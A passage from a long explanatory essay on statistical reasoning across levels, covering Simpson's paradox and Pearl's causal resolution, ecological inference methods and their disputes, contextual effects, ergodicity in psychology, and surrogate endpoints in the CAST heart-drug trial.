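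Lindley and Novick explained the difference by exchangeability, or whether we can treat the next case as one more draw from the cases already recorded. The next patient resembles earlier patients of the same sex, while the next plant resembles earlier plants of its variety, whatever their height. They considered explaining this through cause and effect but decided against it because causation did not seem well defined to them. According to Pearl, Lindley later regretted the decision.

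### Pearl's rule

Pearl's answer starts from a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A path that follows the arrows from the treatment to the outcome carries the effect we want to measure. A path between them that begins with an arrow *into* the treatment, called a back-door path, can produce an association that the treatment didn't cause.

The back-door criterion says when it is right to adjust for a third variable, which means comparing treated and untreated cases separately at each of its values. The variable must not be an effect of the treatment, and adjusting for it must block every back-door path. If it satisfies both requirements, the effect of the treatment follows from

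P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z)·P(Z)

where X is the treatment, Y the outcome and Z the third variable. The notation do(X) means that somebody sets X, as opposed to merely observing it. The formula averages the subgroup rates with the same weights, P(Z), for treated and untreated.

We can apply the rule to the drug table under three different stories.

In the original story, sex is a confounder because it influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. Half of the 80 patients are men, so the formula gives a recovery rate of ½ × 60 + ½ × 20 = 40 per cent with the drug and ½ × 70 + ½ × 30 = 50 per cent without it. The drug does harm, as the separate figures indicate. In a real example, open surgery for kidney stones succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure for both small stones (93 against 87 per cent) and large ones (73 against 69), but less often overall (78 against 83), because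 surgeons used it mainly for large stones. *Causal Confirmation Measures* classes stone size as a confounder and accepts the separate figures.

**A step on the causal path.** Suppose the same figures came from a trial in which doctors assigned the drug by coin toss, and the two groups were patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment instead of men and women. Of the 40 patients on the drug, 30 end up with low pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 others. Within each group, the recovery rate is 10 points lower for patients on the drug, perhaps because of a toxic side effect. But the recovery rate is 40 points higher for patients with low pressure than for those with high pressure, and the drug moves half of its patients into the low-pressure group, which adds 20 points. The net effect is the 10-point gain in the combined figure. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove the benefit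 of lower pressure from the estimate and leave only the side effect.

**A common effect.** Suppose again that doctors assign the drug by coin toss, but replace the men with patients who came to a follow-up visit and the women with patients who did not. The clinic reminds drug patients to come, and patients who have recovered find it easier to travel. With the drug, 90 per cent of recovered patients and 60 per cent of the others come. Without it, 44 and 13 per cent do. Among the patients who come, those without the drug are more likely to have recovered (70 against 60 per cent), because patients who got no reminder came mostly when they were in good health. The drug still raises the recovery rate by 10 points, as the combined figure shows.

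This last distortion is known as Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it for hospital patients in 1946. When two things both influence whether a case gets into the sample, they can become associated inside the sample even if they are unrelated outside it. Pearl illustrates this with two coins. If we toss both and keep only results with at least one tail, a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other, although neither affects the other. Simpson's cards fit the same pattern because the baby preferred red cards to black ones and court cards to plain ones, so colour and type both influenced which cards got dirty. Sorting the cards by dirt created an association between colour and type that was absent from the full pack.

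Adjusting for a third variable can introduce a bias even if the variable came before the treatment. Suppose that, long before treatment, some patients visited a clinic because they were anxious and others because they had early symptoms. Suppose also that anxious patients are more likely to ask for the drug, and that early symptoms make recovery less likely. The visit is then a common effect of anxiety and early symptoms, so adjusting for it biases the estimate of the drug's effect.

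Sometimes neither the combined nor the separate figures are right, because the analyst needs to adjust for more than one variable. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades. Adjusting for age could reverse this, and adjusting for parents' income as well could reverse it again. The analyst can decide which variables to adjust for only by knowing the causes.

### Which effect the question is about

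At Berkeley, an applicant's department was a step on the path from sex to admission. It was not a confounder, because it cannot influence the applicant's sex. If the question is how being a woman affected a person's chances overall, including through her choice of field, Pearl's rule favours the combined figures. But Bickel and his co-authors wanted to know whether the people deciding admissions treated men and women differently. That question concerns the direct effect of sex, apart from its influence on where people applied, and answering it requires comparing applicants within departments.

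Comparing men and women within the same department can also create a spurious difference between them if mathematical preparation affects admission. This is because sex and preparation both influence which department a person applies to, which makes department a common effect of the two. The assumption of equal qualifications rules this out, but Bickel and his co-authors admitted that the assumption was false in its broadest form.

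In early figures on Covid-19, a larger share of people with confirmed infections died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* treats age as an intermediate step between country and death, and says that the choice between combined and separate figures depends on whether one wants the total effect of country or the direct one.

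### Is the paradox wholly causal?

Pearl separates the reversal, which is arithmetic, from the paradox, which is the surprise people feel. He explains the surprise with a theorem. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup and doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes, it must make the outcome more likely in the whole population. People know that a drug doesn't change anybody's sex, so they are right to think that no drug could harm both men and women but help people in general. The reversal surprises them because they read the table as a statement about the drug's effects. Pearl regards the paradox as resolved.

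The econometrician Aris Spanos disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that the paradox arises from a badly specified statistical model, and that false associations disappear once the analyst includes the missing variables. But a causal structure in which the third variable is a confounder can generate exactly the same data as one in which it is an intermediate step. A model that includes the variable will fit equally well in both cases, though adjusting for it is correct only in the first case.

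Epidemiologists had a similar exchange. In *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) treat the three as one "reversal paradox", in which an association changes when the analyst controls for another variable. Arah (2008) replied in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox* that such changes are common and unsurprising. In his view, the task is to explain why people find them paradoxical, which requires causal language.

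Other objections concern why the reversal surprises people. The philosopher Gary Malinas puts the same proportions into an urn of lettered balls, where no letter causes another. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simpson’s Paradox* point out that sorting the balls by letter into two urns before drawing gives the same probabilities as an intervention, so a causal reading is still possible. Branden Fitelson conjectures that people would still find a reversal paradoxical if the treatment slightly changed the sizes of the subgroups. Pearl's theorem does not cover that case, so if Fitelson is right, the theorem cannot fully explain the surprise. Experiments on how people reason could test his conjecture.

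Pearl's explanation of why the paradox surprises people may therefore be incomplete. His account of which figure to act on seems much more secure, because identical tables can require opposite decisions when the causes differ, and none of these objections shows how to choose without knowing the causes.

### How often tables reverse

Pavlides and Perlman (2009) asked how often a random eight-cell table, covering treatment, outcome and one two-way division, would show a reversal. If every possible set of eight proportions is equally likely, the probability is exactly 1 in 60. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, their simulations gave a probability below 3 per cent under this assumption and under another standard one that gives more weight to extreme proportions.

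Real tables are not random in this way, so the chance of a reversal can be lower or higher than 1 in 60. It is lower in a large randomised trial, where the weights are nearly equal. In ordinary records the weights are often very unequal because some factor determines them, as when surgeons choose the operation by the size of the stone. If that factor also strongly affects the outcome, a reversal may be quite likely. Researchers can also divide their data in many ways, such as by age, region or year, and each division is another chance to find a reversal. Ten independent random tables would include at least one reversal about 15 per cent of the time, though this is only a rough guide because ten divisions of one data set are not independent.

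### From tables to correlations

According to Tu and colleagues, the reversal is the same phenomenon whether the variables are categorical, continuous or a mixture. The reversal in the drug table also appears in regression slopes and correlations. If we score each patient 1 or 0 on each variable, as with Robinson's fourfold tables, the regression slope is the difference between the two recovery rates, which is −.10 among men, −.10 among women and +.10 overall. The correlations are about −.09, −.10 and +.10 respectively.

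The covariance splits into a part within the subgroups and a part between them, as in the derivation of Robinson's identity. Among the men, 75 per cent took the drug and 62.5 per cent recovered, compared with 25 per cent and 27.5 per cent among the women. The covariance of these averages is .25 × .175 = +.044, and the covariance within each sex is −.019. They sum to +.025, the covariance over all 80 patients.

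If the two parts have opposite signs, the total takes the sign of the larger one. In the drug table, the part between the sexes is larger, so the pooled correlation has the opposite sign to the correlation within each sex, which is Simpson's paradox. If the part within the subgroups is larger, the pooled correlation has the same sign as that part, and only the correlation of the averages has the opposite sign. Robinson's figures on foreign birth fit this second case, so his most famous reversal is not Simpson's paradox, although unequal group composition causes both. Likewise, a leaderboard of AI models can show a sign reversal even if the pooled data show none.

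The two problems also need different remedies. Records of individuals would have solved Robinson's problem, because the sociologists could then have calculated the individual correlation directly. More records of the same kind do not resolve Simpson's paradox, because even an analyst with complete data on 80 million patients would still need to know whether the third variable was a confounder, a step on the causal path or a common effect.

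## When group data can inform claims about individuals

Robinson showed that an area correlation cannot stand in for an individual one, but he left open how much area figures can tell us about individuals. Sociologists soon took up that question, and two replies appeared in the 1953 volume of the *American Sociological Review*. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out which individual figures the area totals rule out. Leo Goodman looked for an assumption that would let a researcher calculate the individual figures from the totals. Anyone who has only a leaderboard with one average per AI model faces much the same problem.

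### Duncan and Davis's bounds

Freedman, Klein and colleagues, in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1998, reprinted 2009), describe a precinct with 500 registered voters, 100 of them Hispanic, where a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. The ballot is secret, so nobody knows how many of those votes came from Hispanic voters. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 90, because either group is large enough to have cast them all. This is precinct 1 in the table, and the other two precincts are invented.

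| Precinct | Voters | Hispanic voters | Votes for the candidate | Fewest possible from Hispanic voters | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 | 330 | 230 | 330 |
| 3 | 500 | 475 | 400 | 375 | 400 |
| All | 1,500 | 975 | 820 | 605 | 820 |

The minimum is the number of votes left over if every non-Hispanic voter supported the candidate. Precinct 3 has only 25 non-Hispanic voters, so at least 375 of the candidate's 400 votes there came from Hispanic voters. Over the three precincts, between 62 and 84 per cent of Hispanic voters supported the candidate, compared with at most 41 per cent of other voters (215 votes). Hispanic voters therefore supported the candidate at a higher rate, without any assumption about how people vote.

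If a group makes up a share x of an area and the outcome has a rate y there, the group's own rate lies between (y − (1 − x))/x and y/x, or between 0 and 1 where those limits are tighter. Small, homogeneous areas give narrower bounds. An analyst with just the bottom row's totals could conclude only that Hispanic support was between 30 and 84 per cent.

Real bounds are seldom this informative. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, report that the intervals for different groups almost always overlap in practice. In an example from King (1997), *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, two precincts of equal size vote on a proposal. In one, 40 per cent of voters are women and 40 per cent of all voters are opposed. In the other, both figures are 60 per cent. These totals are consistent with every woman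 being opposed and every man in favour, but also with 80 per cent of the men and only 20 per cent of the women across the two precincts being opposed.

### Goodman's regression

Goodman began with an identity. If a is the rate in the group and b the rate among everyone else, the rate in the whole area is

y = a·x + b·(1 − x) = b + (a − b)·x

If a and b are the same in every area, plotting y against x puts the areas on a straight line. Goodman's method, ecological regression, fits this line and reads a and b from its heights at x = 1 and x = 0. For the three precincts, it gives support of 83 per cent among Hispanic voters and 1 per cent among the others. The 83 per cent is slightly above the maximum possible in precinct 2, 82.5 per cent, so the rates cannot have been exactly constant.

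Freedman, Klein and colleagues compare this with what they call the neighbourhood model, which assumes that ethnicity makes no difference to voting within a precinct. Hispanic voters are a fifth of precinct 1, so the model assigns them a fifth of the precinct's 90 votes, or 18. Over the three precincts, it estimates support at 68 per cent among Hispanic voters and 30 per cent among the others, a gap of 38 points, compared with 82 under Goodman's assumption. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, prove that the ratio of the two gaps always equals the squared correlation ratio of group membership (.46 here). The analyst's choice of assumption therefore affects the answer more when the areas differ less in composition.

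McCartan and Kuriwaki explain that Goodman's method allows rates to vary from area to area, so long as the variation is unrelated to the group's share. If it is related, the line can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose 20 per cent of voters in one precinct and 60 per cent in another are Black, and 90 per cent of Black voters support the Democrat in both. White support is 20 per cent in the first precinct and 50 per cent in the second. The Democrat gets 34 and 74 per cent of the vote, and the line through these points predicts 114 per cent support in an all-Black precinct.

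Estimates like this have been presented in court. King advised the state in a 1994 trial over Ohio's legislative districts. An expert witness for the other side used a version of Goodman's regression, a method the US Supreme Court had accepted in 1986. He reported that 109.63 per cent of Black voters in District 42 had voted for the Democrat. King reprints 23 district estimates from the witness's statement, and 13 of them are above 100 per cent.

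Analysts will notice an impossible estimate, but they may miss a wrong one that looks reasonable. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives the example of the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In a survey, only 0.3 per cent of Black respondents who had voted in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. He did worse in South Carolina counties with larger Black populations, but he did better in such counties in North Carolina, which could be naively taken to mean that Black voters favoured him. White support for Wallace in North Carolina was higher where more Black people lived, and Goodman's method cannot accommodate a rate that varies in this way. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that Goodman himself had warned against assuming constant rates.

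### King's combination and the dispute over it

King combined the bounds with the regression. Given an area's totals, one group's rate determines the other's. In precinct 1, if half of the Hispanic voters supported the candidate, they cast 50 of the candidate's 90 votes, and the 400 other voters cast the remaining 40, a rate of 10 per cent. All the possible pairs of rates for a precinct lie on one line segment, whose ends are Duncan and Davis's bounds.

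King then assumes that the pairs for all precincts come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent. His program estimates the centre and shape of that distribution from all the segments. For each precinct, it finds the most probable part of the segment, then adds up the precincts to get the district's rates and a range of uncertainty. No estimate can exceed 100 per cent because each precinct stays on its own segment. But the basic model still assumes, like Goodman's, that the rates are unrelated to the group's share. King added diagnostics for detecting violations and an extended model that lets the rates depend on the share.

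He checked the method against data where the individual answers were known, including voter registration by race in the South and poverty by sex in South Carolina. He claimed that the method gave accurate estimates and stated their uncertainty correctly, even where older methods gave impossible results, though he accepted that no method could be accurate every time.

Freedman, Klein and colleagues tested King's method on other data with known answers. Its estimates were far from the truth and similar to those from ecological regression, its diagnostics were unreliable, and the neighbourhood model was more accurate. King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), accusing the reviewers of misunderstanding or misrepresenting his approach and their own analyses, and of refusing to give him or the journal's editor their data and software. They answered in *Rejoinder to King*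 (reprinted 2009) that the method works if its assumptions hold, but that otherwise both its estimates and its stated uncertainty are unreliable. They added that the individual rates are not identifiable, meaning that different rates fit the same totals equally well.

King's complaint about the data is serious because it concerns whether anyone could check the reviewers' tests. It does not affect the point about identifiability, which follows from having two unknown rates and only one equation for each precinct. More recent tests give further reason for caution. Kuriwaki and McCartan applied old and new methods to election data with known answers, and all of the methods tended to overestimate how differently racial groups vote, partly because Black voters in mostly Black neighbourhoods had a disproportionate influence on the estimate for Black voters as a whole. The neighbourhood model still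 has the opposite problem. It will understate the difference between groups wherever neighbours of different races vote differently in the same direction as the pattern across areas.

### Firebaugh's rule

In 1978, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh generalized Goodman's condition, which concerns groups and rates, in *A Rule for Inferring Individual-Level Relationships from Aggregate Data*. His rule is that group data give an unbiased estimate of the individual-level slope of Y on X only if the group average of X has no effect on Y once individual X is held fixed.

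The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let Y_ij be the outcome for person i in group j, and let it depend on the person's own X and on the group's average:

Y_ij = c + b_within·X_ij + d·X̄_j + error

Averaging over everyone in the group turns X_ij into X̄_j, so the equation becomes

Ȳ_j = c + (b_within + d)·X̄_j + error

A regression on group averages therefore estimates b_within + d, which equals b_within only if d is zero. More groups or better averages cannot separate the two terms, because only their sum appears in the averaged equation. Firebaugh's rule also uses "effect" broadly. If rich areas have a high average X and a high Y for some unrelated reason, d will include that association.

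The rule is about slopes. Even when it holds, the correlation between group averages can be much higher than the correlation between individuals, as Lupia and McCue showed with their formula for voting districts.

### Estimating both slopes

The economist Yair Mundlak arrived at the same equation in 1978 from a different problem. Economists with repeated records of the same firms or households disagreed about how to handle permanent differences between them. Mundlak showed that adding each unit's average of X to the regression gives the same slope for X as comparing each unit only with itself. The usual way to write the regression today is

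Y_ij = c + b_within·(X_ij − X̄_j) + b_between·X̄_j + error

Here b_within compares members of the same group, and b_between compares group averages. Their difference, b_between − b_within, is d, the contextual effect.

Suppose three schools each have three students, and we record weekly hours of private tuition and exam scores:

| School | Hours of tuition | Exam scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 52, 50, 48 |
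| B | 1, 2, 3 | 58, 56, 54 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 64, 62, 60 |

The regression fits exactly, with c = 44, b_within = −2 and b_between = +6. Within a school, a student with one more hour of tuition scores 2 points lower, but a school whose students average one more hour has a mean score 6 points higher. The contextual effect is 8 points, so students with two hours of tuition score 48 at school A, 56 at B and 64 at C.

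A regression of score on hours that ignores the schools gives a slope of +2. This slope is a weighted average of the other two, so it describes neither the within-school nor the between-school comparison. The weight on b_between is the share of the variance in hours that lies between schools, here one half. The precision of b_between depends mostly on the number of groups, so adding students at the same three schools would barely improve it, just as adding prompts barely helps when a panel has few AI models.

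### Why a contextual effect need not be causal

The 8 points could arise even if students gain nothing from their classmates' tuition, because parents who can afford tuition may live near well-funded schools, and ambitious families may choose those schools. The slope within schools is not necessarily causal either. Tuition may go mainly to struggling students, which would produce the −2 even if tuition helps them.

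Measurement error can create a contextual effect where none exists. Suppose each hour of tuition is actually associated with 4 more points, both within and between large schools, but students misremember their hours. Random mistakes largely cancel in a school's average but remain in comparisons between classmates. If these mistakes account for half of the variation in reported hours within a school, b_within falls to 2 while b_between stays close to 4. An analyst would then find a spurious contextual effect of nearly 2 points.

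Some contextual effects are real. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, give the example of sexually transmitted infections, where a person's risk depends on both their own behaviour and how common the infection is in the population around them. The regression gives the size of the difference between the two slopes, but identifying its cause requires other evidence.

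### When the group relation is the one that matters

The psychologists Lubinski and Humphreys (1996), in *Seeing the Forest from the Trees*, argue that for some decisions the relevant correlation is the one between groups, not individuals. When people use psychological tests to predict how groups will perform, reporting the correlation over individuals can lead readers to misinterpret the evidence and dismiss it. Lubinski and Humphreys recommend calculating the correlation from group averages, which makes the test's usefulness hard to overlook.

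The case for using group correlations is stronger than it may sound after Robinson. Suppose a test correlates .30 with job performance. It accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance, so it predicts a single applicant's performance poorly. But if we sort 1,000 people into ten equal bands by test score and average each band, the correlation across the bands is about .95, because the individual differences that the test misses mostly cancel out within a band of 100 people. An employer who hires hundreds of people a year and wants to know how the intake's average performance will vary with its average score has good reason to care about the .95 correlation.

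This is not a fallacy, because the conclusion is about groups. Sorting people by the test score itself also introduces no contextual effect, so the slope across the bands is essentially the individual slope. Schools and states differ from these bands because people did not end up in them by test score alone. The averages of existing groups can still predict similar groups well, but their slope may not apply to individuals.

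Another defence of group-level evidence is that individual relations are incomplete without it. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the 1930 census with a multilevel model, a regression in which each state's level of illiteracy can differ from what the make-up of its population would predict. They divided people into native whites, foreign-born whites and Black people, and recorded whether each state had Jim Crow laws segregating its schools.

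Illiteracy varied substantially between states, and differences in racial and immigrant composition could not explain the variation. It was largest among native whites and smallest among foreign-born whites. The individual associations of illiteracy with race and nativity weakened considerably once the model allowed for differences between states. Subramanian and colleagues also found that the Jim Crow education laws had strong effects, which were greatest for Black people.

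"Revisiting Robinson" concluded that Robinson's readers had learned to avoid the ecological fallacy but were exposed to the opposite one, the individualistic fallacy, which means explaining individual outcomes by individual characteristics alone and ignoring the setting. For example, part of the correlation between race and illiteracy across individuals reflects states' school policies, even though it looks like a fact about the individuals themselves. Krieger, one of the paper's co-authors, told Harvard Medical School that researchers have to consider the individual and the context, "both, not either–or".

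The criticism is persuasive, but it does not justify inferring individual relationships from area averages, because the reanalysis depended on knowing how many people of each group were illiterate within each state. The estimated effect of the laws is also open to the same doubts as any other contextual effect, since states with segregated schools differed from the rest in many other ways.

Loney and Nagelkerke argue that group data can sometimes be better evidence about individual causes than individual data. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets are probably more careful than those who don't, which confounds any comparison between them. A law requiring helmets changes how many people wear them without making anyone more careful. Such a law is an instrumental variable, meaning that it shifts the exposure, affects the outcome only through that exposure, and shares no unmeasured causes with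 the outcome. An instrumental variable must also not shift anyone's exposure in the wrong direction. Local air pollution would break this condition if people in polluted areas stayed indoors so much that they breathed cleaner air than people elsewhere.

These conditions are hard to meet. When Australia made helmets compulsory, surveys found that the number of child cyclists fell by more than the number wearing helmets rose. The law therefore seems to have affected injuries by discouraging cycling as well as by increasing helmet use. Loney and Nagelkerke regard short-term changes in air pollution as a better case, because largely the same people are exposed on high- and low-pollution days.

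### What averages alone cannot supply

Every method here that uses group averages to draw conclusions about individuals needs information or assumptions beyond those averages. Duncan and Davis's bounds need the least, only an outcome with known limits, such as a percentage. Goodman's and King's methods need grounds for believing that a group's rate does not vary with its share of the area, perhaps after adjusting for region or income. Researchers cannot fully test this with the averages. McCartan and Kuriwaki devised a partial test but consider it weak, and they recommend calculating how far a given violation would change the answer. The regression with two slopes requires X and Y for the same individuals, in enough groups to estimate both slopes. An instrumental variable requires knowledge of why the exposure changed. Correlating averages requires none of this if the decision is about groups.

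Group averages may also be inaccurate if they come from samples. Li (2025), in *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets*, simulated 200 groups with a true slope of 1.00, then averaged X and Y over separate samples of 75 per cent of the people. The estimated slope fell to .73. Li's formula, in which the slope shrinks in proportion to the fraction sampled, assumes that groups are just collections of independent individuals. If groups differ systematically and the samples are large, the slope should shrink much less.

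Even an imperfect set of individual records can considerably narrow the range of answers. Elzayn and colleagues wanted to compare Covid-19 vaccination among Republicans and Democrats using county data. They assumed only that the difference between the parties within a county has the same direction as the difference between members of one party who live in counties with more or fewer Republicans. To support this, they linked health records for about a million people to voter registration. Vaccination was lower among Republicans than among Democrats in the same county, and lower among members of the same party in counties with more Republicans. The sample did not represent the country, so they used it only for the direction of these differences. With that assumption, the county figures put vaccination between 61 and 81 per cent for Democrats and between 33 and 56 per cent for Republicans. Duncan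 and Davis's bounds on the same data could not rule out equal rates for the two parties.

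## Evidence from psychology and medicine about single persons and substitute outcomes

Researchers who study voting mostly have to work from area totals, but psychologists can ask one person the same questions a hundred times, and medical researchers can record both a test result and a death for the same patient. Psychologists and medical researchers can therefore calculate a relation at more than one level and compare the results. Medical researchers can also change the test result with a drug and see what happens to the patient.

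### Typing speed and errors

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, retell an example by the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Across people, fast typists make fewer errors, because experienced typists are both quicker and more accurate. But any one typist makes more errors when typing faster than usual. Suppose three typists each work at three speeds:

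| Typist | Words per minute | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30, 40, 50 | 8, 10, 12 |
| Intermediate | 50, 60, 70 | 5, 7, 9 |
| Expert | 70, 80, 90 | 2, 4, 6 |

The typists average 10 errors at 40 words per minute, 7 at 60 and 4 at 80. A typist who is 10 words per minute faster than another therefore makes 1.5 fewer errors on average, but a typist who speeds up by 10 words per minute makes 2 more. A manager who saw only the averages might tell the novice to type at 50 words per minute instead of 40, expecting the errors to fall to 8.5, but they would rise to 12.

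After a year of practice, the novice might instead type like the intermediate typist, faster and with fewer errors. The relation between speed and errors within one person can thus be positive over an afternoon and negative over a year, depending on what made the speed change.

According to *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, such mismatches can arise when two kinds of performance depend on the same resource. People who have more of the resource tend to do better at both, so the correlation across people is positive. But a person who uses more of it on one task has less left for the other. Where there is no such trade-off, the correlation within a person can also be positive. For example, taller people are usually heavier, and a growing child gets both taller and heavier.

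### What ergodicity requires

Psychologists call a process ergodic if the pattern across people at one time is the same as the pattern within each person over time. Peter Molenaar brought the term from physics into psychology in a 2004 paper that called for more study of single individuals. He summarises the argument in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015). Psychological data can be arranged in a cube, with persons along one edge, variables along another and occasions along the third. Testing many people on one day gives one slice of the cube. Testing one person on many days gives a slice at right angles to it, which need not show the same pattern.

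Molenaar relies on a theorem that George Birkhoff proved in 1931. For normally distributed measurements, it requires stationarity and homogeneity. Stationarity means that a person's average stays constant, that there are no cycles, and that the relation between two measurements depends only on the time between them. Homogeneity means that every person follows exactly the same model. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) point out in *Ergodicity in psychology* that this includes having the same average over time.

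We can see why the conditions matter by putting persons in place of areas in Robinson's split of the covariance. If people's ups and downs are independent of one another, then at any one time

covariance across people = average covariance within persons + covariance of the personal averages

Under homogeneity, everyone has the same within-person covariance and the same averages. The last term is then zero, so the covariance across people equals the covariance within each person. Under stationarity, the result doesn't depend on when the psychologist measures.

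Hamaker and Schuurman show how easily homogeneity can fail. In their invented example, a drink makes everyone less anxious by the same amount, but people who drink more are more anxious than people who drink less. This happens because people differ in their average drinking and anxiety, and the positive covariance of those averages outweighs the negative covariance within persons.

Learning and development change people over time, so Molenaar considers these processes almost always non-ergodic. He concludes that if either condition fails, no lawful relation connects the results at the two levels. This is too strong, because the equation above still holds when people differ. But inferring the within-person part from the total also requires knowing the covariance of the averages.

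### Six samples measured at both levels

Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six studies that had measured the same people many times:

- Sample 1 had 78 people, of whom 43 had an anxiety or depressive disorder. They rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 four times a day for 30 days.
- Sample 2 had 69 people in a sleep laboratory, some with post-traumatic stress or panic disorder. The researchers recorded their heart rate and how much it varied with breathing.
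- Sample 3 had 83 people with personality disorders, who rated their mood daily for up to 100 days.
- Samples 4 and 5 had 63 and 64 people from trials of an antidepressant and of mindfulness therapy. They rated their mood up to ten times a day for six days.
- Sample 6 had 535 people from a Dutch diary study, who reported three times a day for 30 days.

Fisher and colleagues correlated two variables within each person's records. They then correlated the same variables across people, separately for each of many occasions. The table gives the average of each set of correlations, with its standard deviation in brackets.

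| Sample and variables | Within persons | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| 1: depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .47 (.23) | .75 (.07) |
| 1: depressed mood and worry | .40 (.22) | .71 (.08) |
| 1: fear and avoidance | .23 (.23) | .46 (.11) |
| 2: heart rate and its variation with breathing | −.35 (.22) | −.39 (.08) |
| 3: positive and negative mood | .05 (.23) | .01 (.09) |
| 4: positive and negative mood | −.33 (.28) | −.26 (.07) |
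| 5: positive and negative mood | −.58 (.21) | −.50 (.09) |
| 6: positive and negative mood, low arousal | −.46 (.21) | −.66 (.07) |
| 6: positive and negative mood, high arousal | −.39 (.22) | −.43 (.08) |

None of the nine averages changes sign between the columns, so the averages show no reversal like the one for typing. However, the correlations for the symptoms in sample 1 are much stronger across people than within persons. For most of the mood measures, the two averages are close.

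The correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −.11 in one person to .89 in another. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that fear and avoidance were positively correlated in every comparison across people, but negatively correlated within a few individuals. This could matter for treatment, because therapists treat phobias by getting patients to stop avoiding what they fear, on the assumption that the fear will then lessen. Fisher and colleagues suggest testing whether patients with no correlation between fear and avoidance fail to respond. Even a negative correlation would not show that the therapy fails, though, because the researchers did not change how much these people avoided things.

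Hormone research gives a similar result. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* reports that people with mood disorders have higher average levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but that the relationship between mood and cortisol differed greatly among the 30 people in one study.

### How large the gap was

Fisher and colleagues put most weight on the standard deviations, which are on average nearly three times as large in the within-person column as in the group column. From this they claim that only 68 per cent of individual correlations fall in the range where group data would predict 99.7 per cent of them to fall.

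This comparison exaggerates the problem. If the relation is stable over time, the correlations computed across people on each occasion all estimate the same number and differ only by chance. For n people and a true correlation r, their standard deviation would be about (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). For the three pairs in sample 1, that is .05, .06 and .09, not far below the reported .07, .08 and .11. The reported standard deviations therefore mostly reflect how precisely the group correlation was estimated, and there is no reason to expect them to predict how much individuals differ.

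The differences between individuals are still real. Each person in sample 1 gave about 130 records, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about .07 in the correlations between depressed mood and loss of pleasure. The observed standard deviation is .23, which implies a standard deviation of about .22 from true differences. Successive records from one person are not independent, so chance would produce somewhat more variation than .07, but the standard deviation was still .22 after Fisher and colleagues removed that dependence.

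The study's comparison of single variables has a similar flaw. For depressed mood, it reports a standard deviation of 22.0 within individuals and 2.8 across people, a ratio of almost 8. But 78 people, more than half of them with a disorder, are very unlikely to differ by so little on a 100-point scale. The 2.8 looks like the standard deviation of the group's average from one occasion to another, which would be roughly 22.0/√78, or 2.5.

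The correlations across people also come from single occasions, so they mix lasting differences between people with passing moods. They correspond to Robinson's total correlation, not his ecological correlation. For depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the correlation between personal averages should be higher than .75, because the within-person correlations lower the total correlation.

Adolf and Fried make a more general objection in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. Group-level and individual-level results can agree once the analyst controls for how people differ or change. They call this conditional equivalence. In Hamaker and Schuurman's alcohol example, subtracting each person's averages would be enough, and the regression with separate within-group and between-group slopes does the same thing. Randomisation can also deal with unmeasured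 differences. If a researcher assigns a treatment at random, the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates its effect on the average person, provided the effect is stable over time.

Adolf and Fried are right that non-ergodic data can still support conclusions about individuals, but an average effect may describe few actual people. A treatment that raises 60 patients' scores by 10 points and lowers 40 patients' scores by 10 has the same average effect, +2 points, as one that raises everyone's score by 2. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* argues that psychologists should design experiments that can show how many participants a claim describes.

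### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as blood pressure instead of strokes or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. Surrogates usually change sooner than the real outcome, so trials can be shorter and smaller. A surrogate is like a proxy in safety tests, and the patient's illness or death is like the risk outcome.

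Extra heartbeats once seemed a good surrogate for sudden death. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, a heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The left ventricle may then contract before it has filled, and these extra beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent deaths.

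The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Patients on the drugs were also 3.6 times as likely to die from an irregular heartbeat.

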